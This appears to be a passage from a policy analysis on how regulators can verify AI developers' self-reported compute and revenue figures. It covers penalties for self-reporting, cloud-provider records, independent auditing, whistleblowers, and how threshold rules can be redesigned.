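AI developers supply most of the figures that decide which rules apply to them. This can be a weakness, but self-reporting can also make enforcement cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that it does so if firms that report their own violations pay smaller penalties than firms that officials catch.

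In their model, officials examine a share p of all firms and fine each violator they find an amount s. A violator that stays silent expects to pay p × s on average, so it will confess if the penalty for confessing, r, is no higher than that:

r ≤ p × s

Suppose the fine is $1 million and officials examine one firm in ten. A violator will then confess if the penalty for confessing is $100,000. Breaking the rule costs it $100,000 on average either way, so the deterrent is just as strong, but officials no longer have to examine the firms that confess. If 200 out of 1,000 firms break the rule and an examination costs $50,000, officials carry out 80 examinations instead of 100 and save $1 million. They have to keep examining the other firms at the same rate, or violators would have no reason to confess.

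The saving can disappear if confessions are expensive to process, or if one official can watch everybody at once. A police officer has to be at the roadside whether or not some drivers admit in advance that they plan to speed. Some violators also won't confess because they don't know they have broken a rule, or because they know officials are unlikely to find them. A little-known AI company with a 2 percent chance of detection expects to lose only $20,000 by staying silent, so it won't pay $100,000 to confess.

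Threshold rules add another difficulty. A developer that admits it is above a threshold also takes on the duties, which might cost $2 million a year. If it stays silent, it pays the fine and the duties only if somebody catches it. Even if the regulator charges nothing for a confession, the developer gains from confessing only if

$2 million ≤ p × (fine + $2 million)

The fine has to be at least $18 million if the chance of detection is one in ten. The table applies the same condition to two companies under the EU law and to the developer described earlier, which wrongly exempted itself for a year.

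| Law | Maximum fine in the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $7 million | 22 percent |
| New York RAISE Act | $19 million | 9.5 percent |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €600 million | €18 million | 10 percent |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | 0.7 percent |

If a court imposed much less than the maximum penalty, the chance of detection would have to be higher. Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement, according to the National Law Review. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a fifth of the assumed cost of the duties.

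SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties as a percentage of computing cost, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A 10 percent penalty on a $300 million training run would be $30 million. Such a penalty grows with the cost of training the model, while a fixed maximum of $1 million matters less to developers as they get bigger.

### Records from cloud companies

Higher fines do little if officials cannot detect a false figure. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a study by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, shows how much an outside record can help. It describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, in which the authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

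People evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported. For income that only the taxpayer reported, the figure was 37 percent in the working version of the study and about 42 percent in a later draft. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so overall evasion was about 2 percent.

People with a lot of self-reported income, such as shopkeepers, might be less honest than employees, which would explain part of the gap. But the fear of getting caught also matters, because the audits led people to report more of this income the following year, as did letters threatening an audit.

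For a developer that rents its computers, the cloud company could play the employer's role. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that compute is fairly easy to verify and has a direct technical link to hardware. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would have put some on computing providers too, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

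In the earlier example, a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. If the cloud company reported that rental, officials would know that the developer can't have used more than about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, the total at full speed. If the developer claims 9 × 10^24, the chips ran at about 35 percent of their top speed, which is plausible. If it claims 4 × 10^24, they ran at only 16 percent, and an official should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since the developer could have used some of the chips to serve customers instead of training a model.

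Reports from cloud companies would be less reliable than Danish wage records. A developer can divide its work among several cloud companies, so someone has to add up their reports, which contain confidential business information. Google and other developers with their own data centers have no outside supplier to report on them. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it, so it has more to lose from an unwelcome report than a bank has from reporting a customer's interest.

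### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors can also provide an outside measurement, but only if they are free to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. A chart of the reports would have shown bunching just below the limit even though the plants had not cut their pollution to meet it.

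In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed how a randomly chosen group of plants was audited. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated (back-checking). The auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed. The plants also reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer rely on a friendly auditor.

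The researchers introduced these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Central payment removes the fear of losing a customer, while back-checks make it riskier to invent a number. A regulator that copied only one might get a much smaller effect.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited annually from January 1, 2028, or within 90 days after a company becomes one. The auditors must have experience in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The developer must send the state a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and publish both.

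However, the developer still hires the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. Only a handful of companies need these audits, so an auditor that loses one customer could lose a large part of its business. Publication gives the auditor some protection, because a report that later proves false would damage its reputation. But the audit requirement can't expose a developer that wrongly believes it is below the revenue threshold, since that developer won't hire an auditor.

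Anthropic's draft federal bill has a similar weakness. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, assess developers periodically, and tell the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer could therefore pay a flat fee, then hire a more lenient evaluator the next time.

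A stronger version would have the state collect the fees and assign evaluators at random from its register. Illinois already plans to divide its administrative costs among large developers, so it could collect audit fees in the same way. Developers would then have to open their trade secrets and unreleased models to outsiders they had not chosen. Random assignment would also work only if there were enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

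Back-checks can catch misreporting by repeating only a sample of tests. If an evaluator runs 20 tests and misreports four of them, a second team that repeats five at random has a 72 percent chance of repeating at least one of those four. But repeating a test of an AI model is harder than measuring a chimney again, because the result can vary from one attempt to the next, and evaluators may honestly disagree about how to score it, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The second team would therefore need the full records of each test as well as the final scores.

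*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommended safe harbors, which would legally protect people who test a model without working for its developer. These outside evaluators depend less on the company's goodwill, but they usually see only the released product and can't check what the company uses internally.

### Whistleblowers and requests for information

California's SB 53 does not require audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

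California's AI safety law limits whistleblower protection to employees who manage critical safety risks, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), so an engineer who counts training compute or an accountant who prepares the revenue figure might not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law may protect them instead. CSIS found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act, while the Illinois law includes them and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

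*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is more favorable to California's approach. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices and then check their claims, which would also produce evidence for better laws. But the report concedes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that the state has so far relied on companies' claims more than it has checked them.

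Some contributors have since joined companies that the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led *The California Report*, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Another contributor moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the report, they finished their work on it before moving. The report deals with questions in which Anthropic and OpenAI have an obvious interest, such as how detailed a developer's safety plan should be, though the contributors' new jobs don't make its arguments wrong.

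The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal site Mondaq gives August 29, but August 24 is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model developers.

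One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor released models. It went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, although the Commission did not name them. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The AI Act's maximum fines also apply to developers that ignore a request for information or give a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its sale. A developer that has quietly chosen a convenient way to count compute must defend its method or risk a fine for misreporting.

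The Commission still has to know which companies to ask. It could identify the 30 companies because anyone could see that their summaries were missing. If a developer wrongly puts its compute at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the lack of a notice won't reveal the error, because developers below the threshold don't have to send one. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models, which could help it find such cases.

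### Changing the threshold itself

Better checks don't stop a developer from gaming a rule lawfully, but a different threshold might.

| Change | Works best against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two triggers is enough | Reducing only the quantity that is easier to change | False figures |
| Longer or overlapping periods | Retiming | Reclassification |
| Duties that phase in | Stopping just short | Firms that hide far above the threshold |
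| Power to designate firms below the threshold | Lawful ways of stopping just short | Firms the regulator doesn't know about |
| Anti-avoidance clauses | Splitting | More efficient training methods |
| Regular updating | Thresholds that technology has overtaken | Gaming between updates |

The earlier argument for applying duties above either of two thresholds, rather than only above both, also holds for compute and revenue. Suppose a developer would lose $5 million by training a weaker model to stay below a compute threshold, but only $100,000 by delaying sales to stay below a revenue threshold. If the duties cost $2 million and apply only above both thresholds, the developer will delay the sales. If they apply above either one, the developer would have to take both steps to avoid them, at a cost of $5.1 million, so it would do better to comply.

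The drawback is that more companies with low-risk models would have to comply. Each trigger also has to measure something specific to AI, because a rule triggered by $500 million in revenue alone would cover supermarket chains.

Averaging sales over overlapping three-year periods makes it harder for a company to get under a threshold by delaying sales. A company with steady annual sales of $540 million can delay $50 million of them and report $490 million for one year, but its three-year average falls only to about $523 million, still above a $500 million threshold. However, averaging worsens the measurement lag for a fast-growing company. One with sales of $6 million, $60 million and $600 million in successive years has an average of only $222 million.

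A rule could cover both companies by applying if either last year's sales or the three-year average exceeds $500 million. This would keep some shrinking companies covered for longer than necessary. For example, a company whose sales fell from $900 million to $500 million and then $300 million would still have an average of $567 million.

In the earlier example, firms up to about $6.7 million above the threshold had a reason to stay below it, because crossing it brought duties costing $2 million. If the cost is instead phased in, rising steadily from zero at $400 million of sales to $2 million at $600 million, no firm would gain by shrinking, since giving up a dollar of sales would save one cent in duties and lose 30 cents of profit.

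Duties are hard to phase in so smoothly, because a developer can't publish half of a risk plan. Lawmakers could instead introduce four duties, each costing $500,000, at different thresholds. If firms were evenly spread, just as many in total would have a reason to stay below a threshold, but each would give up only a quarter as much in sales on average. The state laws already have two such steps.

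**Designation.** The EU's power to designate a model below its compute threshold discourages developers from stopping just short of the threshold only if designation is likely enough. In the earlier example, the firm heading for $103 million gave up $0.9 million in profit to avoid duties that would have cost $2 million. It would still gain from stopping short unless the regulator designated such firms more than 55 percent of the time.

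A designation power could be more useful for models that are risky for reasons unrelated to compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But with such a power, smaller developers can no longer tell from their own figures whether the rule will apply to them.

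One example of an **anti-avoidance clause** is the affiliate clause in SB 53, which could reach major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A broader clause could require regulators to ignore any step that a company takes mainly to stay below a threshold. This would work well against two laboratories with the same owners and staff, but badly against a developer that chooses a more efficient training method, because the method also saves money and the main motive would be hard to prove. A broad clause could also discourage ordinary investment if investors feared that their own sales would bring a small laboratory under the rule.

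**Updating.** *The California Report* recommends that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as the level at which it is set. This matters if compute becomes a poor guide to risk. For example, a compute threshold that falls every year would still miss a model whose abilities come mainly from using more computing power per answer.

American regulators may have limited freedom to make such changes. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses both the end of the courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance. A federal agency that used a vague law to cover many more developers could therefore lose in court.

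Updating a threshold can also encourage developers to change when they train models. Suppose a compute threshold will fall from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations on January 1, and the new threshold applies only to models finished after that date. A developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 operations has a strong reason to finish it in December. Applying the new threshold to older models that are still in use would remove this incentive, but developers would face duties they could not have planned for when they trained those models.

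### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even a regularly updated compute threshold measures the wrong thing. They would regulate large AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks. Drug regulators can focus on individual products because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, where a company's internal failures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

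One example of a threshold would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending shortens the measurement lag. A developer that spent $300 million last year and budgets $1.2 billion for this year would have the duties from January. But officials would need to see its budget, and a developer that budgets $950 million and then spends more than $1 billion could avoid the duties for another year.

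Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that arise under a compute rule but not under a spending rule. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, do all its later computations count as training? If a large model discovers a better design that lets its developer build a powerful small one, does the small one count? States could answer these questions differently, and developers could exploit the differences.

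They see a different problem with rules triggered by dangerous capabilities. If finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it or not to disclose it. OpenAI's cautious ratings suggest that developers don't always act on this incentive, but a company less concerned about its reputation might.

Company-wide rules could also address risks that don't depend on any one model, such as a foreign government stealing the method for building a powerful model or an employee sabotaging the systems that protect it. Developers could report regularly on new abilities in all their systems, so nobody would have to decide whether a small change had created a "new model".

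One objection is that a developer could divide its research spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as common-control tests in banking law. They also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a sham division would be obvious. This reply works well against splitting but less well against reclassification, because officials can more easily see who owns a company than what its engineers work on.

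Putting all the duties behind one threshold also makes the notch larger. If the duties cost $2 million for each of a developer's five models, crossing the threshold costs $10 million. A developer planning to spend $1.01 billion would have a strong reason to cut or relabel slightly more than $10 million of research to stay below the $1 billion threshold. The largest developers spend far more than that, so this would matter mainly to the next-largest companies.

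Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the rule. They think it could be a sensible intermediate step. The state laws come close to this, since their duties include managing the risks of internal use. Under a hybrid, there would still be disputes about how to count compute, but a developer that has already trained one model above the threshold would gain less by keeping another below it.

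They take more seriously the objection that small companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models, which neither a high spending threshold nor a hybrid would fully cover. They argue that the leading developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They therefore favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would give some protection whether or not a rule covers the model's developer.
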